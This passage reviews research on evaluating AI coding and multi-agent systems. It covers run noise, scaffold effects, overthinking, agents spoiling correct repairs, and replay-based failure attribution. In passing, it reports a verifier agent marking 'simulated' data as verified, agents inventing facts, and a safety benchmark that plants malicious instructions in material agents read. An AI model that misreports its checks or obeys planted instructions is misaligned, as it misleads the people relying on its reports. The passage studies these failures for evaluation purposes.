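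### How much do identical runs differ?

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* ran the whole benchmark ten times with each of 12 set-ups, changing nothing between runs. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always choose the most likely next token, did not remove the variation, because the software and hardware that run the model still introduce tiny differences.

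A small difference early in a run can change its outcome. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a Django task before one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed. Scores can vary extremely widely on longer tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes an agent whose scores on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although every run began from the same state.

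A drop of 2 or 3 points between two single runs could therefore be noise. If the score of a full benchmark run has standard deviation σ, the number of runs each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ².

The median standard deviation in the 12 set-ups was 1.5 points. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each version, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

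Running both versions on the same tasks also helps. The standard error of 2.2 points for the calendar agent's 6-point gain assumed that the two sets of results were independent. Suppose instead that the developer matches them task by task and finds that the new system passes *b* = 90 tasks that the old one failed, and fails *c* = 30 that the old one passed. The standard error of the difference is then

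√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *N*) / *N*,

which is 1.1 points for *N* = 1,000 tasks, half the earlier figure. Pairing helps because most tasks are easy or hard for both versions and so cancel out. If the two sets of results really were unrelated, *b* and *c* would be about 276 and 216, and the standard error would be back at 2.2 points.

Tian and colleagues found three further traps in their own measurements:

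- **Timing.** The same set-up on two different nights could differ by 0.05, which is more than most removals changed the score. They therefore made nearly all their comparisons within one night.
- **Selection.** A version that wins a contest between candidates has usually been a little lucky. Three winning versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when they were chosen, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 when run again. An ablation should compare against the second kind of score.
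- **Dead code.** One change that passed the selection switched on a self-check whose prompt file did not exist. Removing it would have shown no effect, and a reader might have concluded that self-checks are useless.

A trace can reveal dead code by showing whether a component ran. Tian and colleagues now require evidence that a new component ran at least once before they judge its effect. Counting how often it ran is also useful, because that limits how much it could have changed the score, as it does for a fallback.

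### Does the scaffold still matter?

The model is the largest component of any agent system, and some researchers argue that the scaffold now adds little to it. Mehtiyev and Assunção used SWE-bench Verified to compare agents that share a model but have different scaffolds, which they call frameworks.

| Model | Higher-scoring framework | Lower-scoring framework | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenHands, 53.0% | SWE-agent, 33.6% | 19.4 points |
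| Claude 4 Sonnet | OpenHands, 70.4% | SWE-agent, 66.6% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Sonar, 79.2% | OpenHands, 78.3% | 0.9 points |

Changing the model made a much larger difference. Scores varied by 51.5 points across six models in SWE-agent and by 31.5 points across six in OpenHands. Agents with the same model also tended to solve the same tasks. Two frameworks running Claude Opus 4.5 had the same outcome on 93% of tasks, while pairs of models in the same framework had the same outcome on 47% to 88%. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that success depends mainly on the model and that the framework matters less with each generation.

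The trend is less clear than it looks from the three gaps. The last row compares a different pair of frameworks from the first two. A third framework, EPAM-AI, scored 76.8% with Claude 4 Sonnet, so the full spread for that model is 10.2 points. The data are leaderboard entries with one run per task, so a gap of 0.9 points is indistinguishable from zero. The models used in SWE-agent also span several generations, from GPT-4 to Claude 4 Sonnet, so they would be expected to differ more than competing frameworks do.

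Scores on this benchmark may also have little room left to rise, because OpenAI found faulty tests in at least 82 of the 500 tasks. A ceiling cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap between OpenHands and SWE-agent had already shrunk to 3.8 points when both scored around 70%.

On harder tasks, the scaffold still makes a clear difference. Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the 0.9-point gap, gained 9.5 points on SWE-bench Pro when it moved from the standard scaffold to Claude Code. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite another benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam*, on which changing the scaffold shifted scores by 4.9 to 7.2 points, about a third as much as changing the model did. In their own experiments on writing verifiers for τ²-bench, agreement with the official verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 across seven ordinary scaffolds using the same model.

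In *Parthenon Law*, Geng and Liu (2026) studied long legal tasks such as drafting a memo from a file of source documents. They kept the model and the coding agent that ran it fixed, and added their own framework of legal reference material, checking tools and written procedures. The share of grading criteria met rose by 13.8, 10.2 and 7.4 points for three models. The framework helped every model, but the one that scored highest without it gained least. Geng and Liu refined the framework using scored failures on the same benchmark, so an independent test might find smaller gains.

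A scaffold can also work well with one model and poorly with another. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that the open model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified with a minimal scaffold and only 34.9% with R2E-Gym, which has more features. With ten runs of each, noise cannot explain a gap of 28.6 points. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers trained it with R2E-Gym, did slightly better with that scaffold than with the minimal one (34.4% against 31.4%), so a developer who tested only Devstral-2 would wrongly conclude that R2E-Gym is worse for every model.

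Tian and colleagues offer a possible reason why scaffold effects shrink for some tasks and persist for others. After training on runs from an improved travel-planning scaffold, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.454 with the original scaffold, about the same as the 0.442 it had scored with the improved one before training. The changes to that scaffold were mostly instructions on how to work, which the model could learn. On a set of web tasks, much of the improvement came from showing the model the last two pages it had visited instead of one. Training on those runs gave no measurable gain with either scaffold. If this holds for larger models, new generations will learn the advice in today's scaffolds but still depend on scaffolds for information they cannot otherwise see.

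## When is an agent doing more work than the task needs?

An ablation changes the agent system, but an analyst can also leave the system unchanged and ask how much of its work was needed to get the result. Suppose that in run A, where the calendar agent's first edit was correct, the agent had run the tests ten more times and read every function that calls `days_between` before submitting. The grade would be the same, but the run might cost three times as much.

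People use "overthinking" and "waste" for several different problems, which need different measures.

| Problem | Measure | What the measure requires |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition without new information | Share of calls that repeat an earlier call and get the same output, with no change in between | Full tool calls and outputs |
| Work after a correct solution exists | Share of steps after the first state that would pass the grader | A saved copy of the work after every step, and a grader to run on each copy |
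| Deliberation in place of action | Reasoning tokens per action, or a judge's score for the trace | Token counts for each step, or the visible reasoning |
| Reasoning that uses up the room for an answer | Share of replies that reach the token limit before the answer begins | The stop reason of each model call, and a marker between reasoning and answer |

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes two kinds of unnecessary work in its classification of agent failures. "Step Loop" means repeating earlier steps without justification, and "Termination Miss" means continuing after the task is complete. Counting identical commands alone would overstate unjustified repetition, because an agent that runs the same tests after each new edit learns something each time.

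### Steps after the first correct repair

Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved a coding agent's changes after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each distinct version. If *F* is the first step whose version passes and *S* is the last step of the run, the share of the run that comes after the first correct repair is

(*S* − *F*) / *S*.

The agent never saw these test results, so the measurement could not affect its behaviour. The table gives medians for SWE-bench Verified.

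| Model | Step of first correct repair | Steps after it | Share of run after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 6 | 36% |

In the later steps, the agents mostly ran tests and other checks (48% to 63% of these steps, depending on the model and benchmark) or read code (15% to 29%). These steps probably account for a larger share of tokens than of steps, because each model call includes the conversation so far. With Laguna-XS.2, the typical input was 78% longer at the end of the run than at the first correct repair.

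A repair is "correct" here if it passes the hidden tests. If those tests miss a fault, the measure counts a useful search for that fault as unnecessary work.

An agent cannot see the hidden tests, so its best available sign of success is passing the tests it can run. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B issued 18 more commands after its first passing test run. These commands accounted for 42% of the cost of runs that reached a passing test in mini-SWE-agent, and 66% in SWE-agent. In mini-SWE-agent, 80% to 87% of the runs ended with the same repair that had already passed.

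An agent can also do unneeded work in the repair itself, by making edits that the fix does not require. One remedy is to undo each edit in turn and leave it out if the agent's own tests still pass. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) simulated this on 6,724 repairs. The method removed 70% of the unneeded edits. But the agent's tests were too weak to separate needed edits from unneeded ones, so only 57.5% of the removed edits were unneeded, and about one repair in eight no longer passed the study's full checks.

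### Correct work that the agent then spoils

An agent that keeps working longer than it needs to can damage its earlier work as well as waste tokens. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, examined 914 failed SWE-agent runs on SWE-bench Verified in which the agent had edited the right functions but submitted a wrong repair. In 97 of them (10.6%), the agent made an edit that closely resembled the reference repair, then overwrote or damaged that edit later.

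In one of these runs, GPT-5 was repairing matplotlib so that legends would work on part of a figure. At turn 48 it replaced the class `Figure` with the more general `FigureBase`, as the reference repair does. At turn 70 it added a change that the reference repair does not contain, and the submitted repair failed.

Kim and colleagues selected the 97 runs because the earlier edit in each contained more than half of the tokens that the reference adds and more than half of the lines it deletes. Code can meet that standard and still be wrong, and not all of the runs contained a correct repair. On closer comparison, 30 of the 97 edits nearly or exactly matched the reference. Five of those were identical to it, and all five passed the hidden tests.

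*Termination Lag* gives a better estimate of how often agents spoil correct work, because it tests every version. Among runs that reached a correct repair, 1% to 8% ended with a wrong one, depending on the model and benchmark. In another 3% to 31%, the agent broke the repair and then fixed it again.

In Kim and colleagues' data, the rate of spoiled repairs was unrelated to run length (rank correlation 0.001), staying at about 10% to 11% from the shortest quarter of the runs to the longest. But thrashing, their term for when the agent edits the right file at least three times and keeps none of the edits, rose from 10.5% of the shortest runs to 52.9% of the longest. The definition partly explains this rise, since a longer run has more room for three edits. Thrashing also makes a run longer.

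A step limit is therefore a poor way to prevent spoiled repairs. Kim and colleagues propose saving any version that passes the tests, which would have preserved the five identical repairs. However, they confirmed those five with hidden tests, which a deployed agent does not have. They also estimate that testing after every relevant edit could multiply the number of test runs by 10 to 40.

### Deliberation in place of action

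Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of seeking feedback from the environment. They describe three patterns in coding agents:

- In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps planning and hardly acts.
- In rogue actions, it issues several dependent actions at once without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
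- In premature disengagement, it stops because it predicts the outcome instead of checking it.

The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score roughly 4,000 SWE-bench Verified traces from 19 models on a scale from 0 (appropriate interaction) to 10 (complete detachment from feedback). Claude scored each trace without information about whether the repair had passed. Four experts scored 20 of the traces by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. Among the reasoning models, each additional point was associated with a success rate 7.9 percentage points lower.

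That correlation does not show that overthinking causes failure, because smaller models had higher overthinking scores and would probably solve fewer tasks anyway. The score also does not measure how much a model reasons. OpenAI's o1 scored higher at low reasoning effort (2.8) than at high effort (2.4), and the scale counts premature disengagement as overthinking, although an agent that disengages prematurely does too little work.

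The abstract reports that choosing the run with the lower overthinking score improved performance by almost 30% and cut costs by 43%, but the two figures have different baselines.

| Method with o1 | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run, low effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| Two runs, low effort, keep the lower score | 27.3% | $800 |
| Three runs, low effort, keep the lowest score | 30.3% | $1,200 |
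| One run, high effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |

The 30% improvement is relative to one low-effort run, which costs half as much as two. The 43% saving is relative to the high-effort run, which solved more tasks. The $800 is twice the $400 cost of one low-effort run, so it leaves out the cost of the judge. Still, picking one of the two runs at random would solve about 21% of the tasks, so the score helps identify the better run. Since the judge looks for agents that gave up or never checked their work, it may partly be acting as an ordinary verifier.

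Later studies mostly vary a model's reasoning-effort setting instead of scoring its traces. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, which covered models including Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4.1 and o4-mini. Chance would produce a similar result if effort had no effect, so this is evidence of little benefit rather than harm.

Newer models seem to use extra effort better. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on company data tasks, found that the GPT-6 and Claude models with effort settings scored higher with each increase in effort. Moving from high to extra-high effort added 1.9 to 11.5 points. Some other models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max, scored lower above medium effort, but the drops were under 2 points and within the noise.

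*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that higher effort often solves more tasks overall but fails some that lower effort had solved, and that it spends more on tasks that lower effort already solves. Part of the loss is ordinary variation, since repeating a run at the same effort would also lose some tasks. Geng and Liu tested ten legal tasks and found that accuracy on a few fell by more than half at the highest effort setting, because the extra reasoning reinforced a wrong approach.

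Where the reasoning happens also matters. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a team of small Qwen3-8B agents in which an orchestrator plans and sub-agents search the web, write code and read files.

| Reasoning enabled in | Score on GAIA | Added time per question |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 12.7% | – |
| Sub-agents only | 15.8% | 77% |
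| Orchestrator only | 23.0% | 8% |

With reasoning, the orchestrator made 1.1 tool calls per question instead of 2.7, which offset most of the time it spent thinking. In this case, replacing tool calls with reasoning also improved the team's results.

### Ten times the tokens for the same error reduction

In *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy*, Chauhan and Pendyala (2026) let 15 small open models control HAProxy, a program that distributes web requests among servers. Roughly a third of the servers returned errors on 5% of requests throughout each ten-minute run. Every ten seconds, the model read the error rates and could reduce a server's traffic or take the server out of service.

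| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Median tokens per step | 157 | 1,546 |
| Median reduction in errors | 86.6% | 86.3% |
| Runs ending with exactly the faulty servers out of service | 22.3% | 38.4% |
| Median decisions completed, of 60 | 60 | 50 |

The additional tokens did not improve the measure that users would notice. The better end state could still matter to an operator who leaves the servers as the agent left them. However, the two groups in that row seem to contain different models. Their rates, 22.3% and 38.4%, correspond to 25 and 43 of 112 runs, and those totals fit only if the first group includes the three Granite models, which have no reasoning mode, and the second includes GPT-OSS, which always reasons. Granite's smallest model never took a server out of service, so reasoning may explain only part of the rise.

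Slow reasoning also hurt performance directly, because the model missed its next chance to act. At high effort, GPT-OSS completed a median of 27.5 of the 60 decisions. It reduced errors by 74.0% at high effort and 88.5% at low effort.

Of the 149 runs that at some point had identified exactly the faulty servers, 83 had undone that decision by the end. Some of these reversals may have come from following the prompt, which told the model to restore a server's traffic gradually once its errors had stayed at zero. A server that receives no traffic returns no errors, so a faulty server could meet that condition. Counting every reversal as a reasoning failure may therefore overstate how often the model second-guessed itself.

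### Reasoning that leaves no room for an answer

A model's reasoning and final answer usually share one limit on output tokens. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, define overflow as a reply that reaches the limit while the model is still reasoning, so it contains no answer. They tested seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on programming tasks, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. Most models rarely overflowed on short functions, but several overflowed in more than half of their replies on harder tasks.

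A simple search found loops in 94% of the overflowing replies, but in only 1% of the replies that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still produced an answer. The search takes the last 64 characters of the reasoning, looks for their previous occurrence and checks whether the text between the two keeps repeating. It counts the repetition as a loop only if it covers at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles.

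A developer can use this distinction to decide what to change. Raising the limit can help a model that is still making progress, as it did in the experiment by Dip and colleagues on mathematics problems, but a model in a loop would probably reach the higher limit too.

Twist and colleagues also tried forcing models to stop reasoning and answer after a set number of tokens. With the best cut-off, CodeReason-7B's average accuracy rose by almost 20 percentage points, and Llama-R1-8B used 61,000 tokens per correct answer, down from about 300,000. These gains are somewhat optimistic because Twist and colleagues chose each model's best cut-off using the same tasks on which they measured the gains. Turning reasoning off altogether would hurt some models. On two sets of competition problems, Qwen3-32B scored 25 and 30 points higher with reasoning than without it.

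These were single replies without tools, and the models always chose the most likely next token, which may affect how often they loop. An agent can sometimes recover from one lost reply by trying again, but recovering is harder when reasoning from many steps fills the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in. In *Argo-Bench*, all 65 runs that exhausted the window came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which had the shortest window.

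### Does a large token count mean waste?

Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 3.3 times the 6.5 billion that Claude Opus 5 used on the same tasks. Some of the extra 15 billion tokens may have helped Sonnet 5 solve tasks it would otherwise have failed, so the totals alone don't show that it wasted all of them.

Tokens per solved task is a better measure. It divides all tokens, including those from failed runs, by the number of tasks solved. Less reasoning does not always lower this figure. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test of tool use, Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about the same number of tokens at every effort level, but completed 55% of the episodes at the lowest level and all of them at the highest.

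Failed runs account for much of the spending. Yang and colleagues calculated that perfect hindsight, which no real system has, could save 73% to 90% of the cost of their runs. About half of the saving would come from stopping as soon as the repair was correct, and the other half from abandoning runs that never succeed. High spending does not reliably predict failure, because successful runs can be longer than failed runs of the same task.

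Faulty tasks may also cause some of the failures. Tokens spent on a faulty task, like those in Terminal-Bench 2.0, look like waste by the agent until someone repairs the task.

### Stop the extra work and see whether accuracy holds

Checking a repair can be worthwhile even if it changes nothing in most runs. Suppose the calendar agent's first repair is correct in 80 of 100 runs, and further testing uses 5,000 tokens per run. The testing leads the agent to fix 10 of the 20 wrong repairs and break one of the correct ones, so passes rise from 80 to 89, at about 56,000 tokens for each additional pass. The testing changed nothing in 79 of the passing runs, but the agent could not have identified those runs in advance.

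In hindsight, the work an agent does after its first edit can look unnecessary even when it raises the solve rate. In *Termination Lag*, the first edit was already correct in 82% of the Qwen3-Coder runs on SWE-bench Verified that reached a correct repair. That figure excludes runs that never reached one. If the agent had always submitted its first edit, it would have solved about 36% of all tasks instead of 43.8%. For Laguna-XS.2, the same calculation gives 41% instead of 56%.

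To find out whether work is unnecessary, an analyst can cap or stop it and measure how much work that saves and how accuracy changes. The stopping rule may use only information that the agent has at the time. If the rule only ends the run, the analyst can apply it to recorded runs, because everything before the stop would have happened anyway. This requires a saved copy of the work at the stopping point. Reusing recorded runs is also much more precise than comparing separate runs. Yang and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point change takes 56 tasks with recorded runs and about 1,200 with new ones.

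Stopping the agent once its tests had passed twice on the same repair saved 23% of the cost on 386 new runs in mini-SWE-agent and lowered the success rate by 1.0 percentage point. The saving is well supported, but the result was too uncertain to show that the loss in success rate stays within the 2-point limit set before the test.

Their formula helps explain why the same rule can be safe for one agent and harmful for another:

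change in success rate = −*r* × *u* × *δ*.

Here *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops, *u* is the share of those in which the agent would have changed its repair, and *δ* is the share of those changes that would have fixed a wrong repair minus the share that would have spoiled a correct one. If *r* is 80%, *u* is 25% and *δ* is 10%, the success rate falls by 2 points. In Yang and colleagues' data, stopping lowered the success rate by 2.8 points for SWE-agent and only 0.3 for mini-SWE-agent, mainly because SWE-agent changed its repair after a pass four times as often. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *δ* was negative, so stopping early raised the success rate.

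The test also needs tasks on which accuracy could change. Liu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels on two software tasks and got the same scores at every level, although the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest on one task. The model already got full marks at the default setting, so more effort could not raise its scores.

A cap can also lower a slow scaffold's score. With the same OpenAI model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that switching from the Codex scaffold to Terminus-2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when they raised the budget for each task. Terminus-2 needed the extra time to finish, though under the original budget that time could easily have been mistaken for waste.

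## How can one show that an event in the trace caused the failure?

A cap on an agent's work affects every run, so it cannot explain why one particular run failed. Explaining that requires evidence about a single event. Suppose that in run D of the calendar agent, the model opened `calendar.py`, found an outdated comment with the rule that every fourth year is a leap year, wrote a repair based on that rule, saw the visible tests pass and submitted. An analyst could blame the comment, the edit, or the decision to submit without trying the year 1900. All three came before the failing grade, so timing alone does not show which one caused the failure.

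Saying that an event caused the failure means that the run would have been more likely to pass without it. The trace records only what happened. An analyst can read it and judge what would have happened otherwise, or restore the run to an earlier point, change something and run it again to see what happens.

### Labels for types of failure

Analysts who judge by reading the trace often use labels from a fixed list. One widely used list, MAST (the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor specifications, misalignment between agents, and faulty verification. The modes come from runs of seven multi-agent systems. Its developers worked with six human experts to refine the list, repeatedly checking whether annotators agreed, and reached a Cohen's κ of 0.88.

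The developers also had an LLM apply the list. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), its accuracy against the experts was 94%, with a κ of 0.77. Since

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

these figures imply a chance agreement of about 74%. Most modes are probably absent from most runs, so an annotator can often agree with the experts by leaving a box empty. A κ of 0.77 is still good, and it suggests that an LLM can apply these labels much as an expert would.

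Annotators can agree on a label even when the behavior it describes did not cause the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to failed and successful runs and compared how often "incorrect verification" appeared in each.

| Model | Failed runs with the label | Successful runs with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

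The incorrect-verification label is more common in failed runs for all three models, but half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs have it too. An annotator who knows that a run failed may also be more likely to judge its verification incorrect, in which case the label partly reflects the grade.

The share of failures with a given label can also depend on the benchmark's design. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give an example from ActBench, a safety benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. The instructions arrived in a response from an online service in 84.9% of the runs with an unsafe action, but 84.6% of the tasks used that channel. After adjusting for the type of attack and the type of risky behaviour, the odds ratio between the two channels was 1.15, with a 95% interval from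 0.63 to 2.02, so the data do not show that either channel is more dangerous.

### Labels for the decisive step

Who&When, the collection of 184 failed multi-agent runs, has a more specific label. Its annotators marked the earliest step at which replacing the agent's wrong action with a correct one would have led to success. This definition is causal, but they applied it by reading the traces and did not rerun the system with the correct action. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes the same practice for runs that average 29 steps in one set and 120 in another. Its annotators saw the opinions of three LLMs before labelling, which makes long traces more manageable but may bias the human labels towards the models' answers.

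Automatic methods predict these labels from the trace. In the original study, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), the best accuracy was 53.5% for the responsible agent and 14.2% for the exact step. Later methods have reached a step accuracy of about 29% on the hand-crafted runs and 52% on the runs by automatically assembled teams.

These percentages need a baseline. If 30% of a dataset's labels fell on the second step, a program that always answered "step 2" would score 30% without reading the traces. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies label position as the main confound in such scores, so it reports how much a method gains over guessing from position.

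The labels are also uncertain. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 29 Who&When runs on GAIA questions and found 14 labels doubtful. In nine of those runs, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents were at fault together, as when an orchestrator told the web surfer to click a nonexistent control and the web surfer clicked an unrelated one. In seven, the labelled step contained no clear error. Some runs had more than one problem. GPT-5 matched 53% of the clear labels and only 7% of the doubtful ones. The doubtful labels therefore probably explain some of the low accuracy, although those runs may also be harder to analyse.

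### Faults that enter early

Wang and colleagues, who discovered the script-supplied answers in Who&When, also analyzed 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. They recorded where the earliest fault that led to each failure entered, how it spread, when the failure became visible, and whether anything in the trace contradicted the mistaken belief.

In the 88 runs from Who&When, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between that point and the visible failure was 67% of the run. The fault entered at the labelled decisive step in 40 runs, before it in 37 and after it in 11. In the 37 runs where it entered earlier, the agents' plan or list of facts had usually contained the wrong assumption before any agent acted on it.

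In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the mistaken belief or action before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but continued anyway. One verifier, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

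The 72% figure has no comparison group because every run in the study failed. Agents may ignore just as much evidence in successful runs, without harm. The figure is better support for building a monitor that looks for contradictions than for the claim that ignoring them caused 72% of the failures.

The study also shows that runs with the same failure label can begin with different problems. Of the 44 runs with "incorrect verification", 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabricated fact, 6 with a garbled handoff between agents, 4 with a misread observation and 2 with a defective task description. A verifier that asks for the source of every claim might catch the fabricated facts, but it would miss a garbled handoff, where the agents correctly answer a question the user didn't ask.

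Claude, an LLM, did all the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have no figures for its agreement with human annotators. They expect that a human check could change some labels for how faults began, which would alter the counts in the previous paragraph. As a partial check, they compared the origins Claude marked with the decisive steps that humans labeled in Who&When, and found them within one step of each other in 59% of runs. The two need not coincide, and the human labels are uncertain too.

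### Does an LLM judge only move the grading problem up a level?

An LLM that explains why a run failed can be wrong, just as an LLM that checks a grader can, so it seems to need another judge to check its explanation.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this worry in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each of 47 failed coding runs, and mixed in ten successful runs without telling the models.

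| Judge | No mistake found in a failed run | Mistake marked in a successful run | Same answer three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 15 of 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 47 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 20 |
| o3 | 13 of 47 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 20 |

The newest judges are the most consistent, but they find mistakes almost everywhere. Some of those mistakes may be real, since an agent can make an error and fix it later. But if a judge marks similar mistakes in runs that pass, its mark on a failed run is weak evidence of what caused the failure. Apart from the two GPT-6 models, which are near-duplicates, the judges that agreed most were GPT-5.5 and o3, and they chose the same step in only 21 of the 57 runs.

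An analyst can test a judge's diagnosis by rerunning the agent instead of asking another judge. If the judge identifies step 12 as the cause, the analyst can restart the agent several times from just before step 12 and several times from just after it, then compare how many runs pass the benchmark's grader. The grader can be wrong, but it evaluates new runs, not the same trace again. The judge is still useful for suggesting which steps to test.

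*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a suspect step and re-executes the run on programming and mathematics tasks, but on web-browsing tasks an LLM predicts the outcome from the edited trace. The browsing results therefore depend on the LLM's judgment.

### Restarting a run from every step

Shen and colleagues carried out this test along the whole length of a run. Let V(*t*) be the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the state after step *t* with its remaining budget. The loss at step *t* is

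V(*t* − 1) − V(*t*).

In a failed run, V starts at the agent's usual pass rate for the task and ends at zero, so the losses add up to that pass rate. For run D, the values might look like this:

| Point in the run | Chance of passing from here | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | – |
| The model lists the files | 70% | 0 points |
| It reads the outdated comment | 30% | 40 points |
| It writes the wrong repair | 20% | 10 points |
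| It sees the visible tests pass | 5% | 15 points |
| It submits | 0% | 5 points |

The repair is the first visible mistake, but it accounts for only 10 of the 70 points.

Shen and colleagues estimated V by rebuilding intermediate states of each run and letting the agent continue from them. They rebuilt each state by executing the run's recorded commands in a fresh container. The agent continued at least eight times from each selected step, and more often around the largest drops in V. The agent was mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.6-27B, working on SWE-bench Verified. The 47 failed runs required an average of 331 continuations each.

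Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers named the step where the chance of success fell most. At 64 of the 95 marked steps that Shen and colleagues tested, the chance did not fall. Some of those steps came so late that it was already close to zero. The steps that mattered often looked harmless. In one run on matplotlib, a file search led the agent to the wrong class, and successes fell from 9 in 32 continuations to none in 32.

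The seven matches somewhat understate the judges' ability because the reference is imprecise. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found the exact step with the largest loss only 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss, so asking for one decisive step was not a good question.

Restarting the agent is a more practical way to test the labels. Restarting at points chosen from the measured values would raise the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, assuming the method never interrupts a run that would have passed. Restarting at a judge's label would instead lower the expected success rate by 3 to 8 points. When Shen and colleagues actually restarted the agent at the points chosen from the measured values, it succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% when it continued without a restart.

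The largest loss came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that faults enter early, although the tasks and definitions differ. The choice of annotator remains a concern. Shen and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 and a human engineer label some of the runs. Of the ten successful runs, Claude marked a mistake in none and the engineer in one, far fewer than the GPT-6 judges did. Even so, the chance of success did not fall at 9 of the 12 Claude labels tested, or at 5 of the engineer's 10.

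Sometimes no event in the trace caused the failure. *Before the Fall* used replay to compare the chance of failure partway through a run with the chance at the start. Of 25 failed runs on tasks such as refunds and calendar changes, 13 had reached a point where failure became more likely. Another five were failures from the start because the agent could not do the task. The remaining seven gave unstable results.

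### Passes that depended on luck

The same measure can identify lucky successes. In a passing run, V ends at 100%, so the changes in V add up to 100% minus the agent's usual pass rate. Run B of the calendar agent passed on its third attempt, after two bad edits. If nine in ten fresh runs also pass, trial and error works reliably on this task, but if only two in ten do, run B was mostly luck and its trace would be a poor example of how the agent repairs software.

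Restarting run B just before its third edit would help show whether the agent understood the bug or guessed. An agent that understood it would usually write a correct edit again, so V would already be high. If the agent was instead trying one change after another, V would be low until the edit that happened to work.

Lucky passes may be common. Shen and colleagues ran their agent eight times on each of 150 tasks, and about 816 of the 1,200 runs (68%) passed. The agent passed 77 tasks every time, which accounts for 616 of those passes. The other 200 or so, about a quarter of all passes, were on tasks the agent also failed at least once. A single run per task would not distinguish these passes from the dependable ones.

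### Restore the run, change one thing and continue

In the table for run D, the chance of passing fell when the model read the comment. But the model read the rest of the file in the same step, so the fall might have another cause. The analyst can test the comment itself:

1. Restore the run to the point just after the model read the file, and make 40 copies.
2. In 20 copies, replace the comment with the correct leap-year rule, both in the conversation and in the file. Leave the other 20 unchanged.
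3. Let all 40 continue with the same settings and limits, and grade the results.
4. Compare the two pass rates.

If 14 of 20 edited copies and 6 of 20 unedited ones pass, the correction raised the pass rate by 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 68 points. Without the unedited copies, the analyst would have credited the correction with all 14 passes, although about six would probably have happened anyway. Smaller effects need far more runs, and an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% requires about 350 copies in each group.

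The analyst also has to decide what to hold fixed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that editing only the conversation measures the effect of what the agent sees. If the file still contained the old comment, the model could read it again. If an agent has already cancelled the wrong booking and the analyst deletes that mistake from its history, the database no longer matches the conversation.

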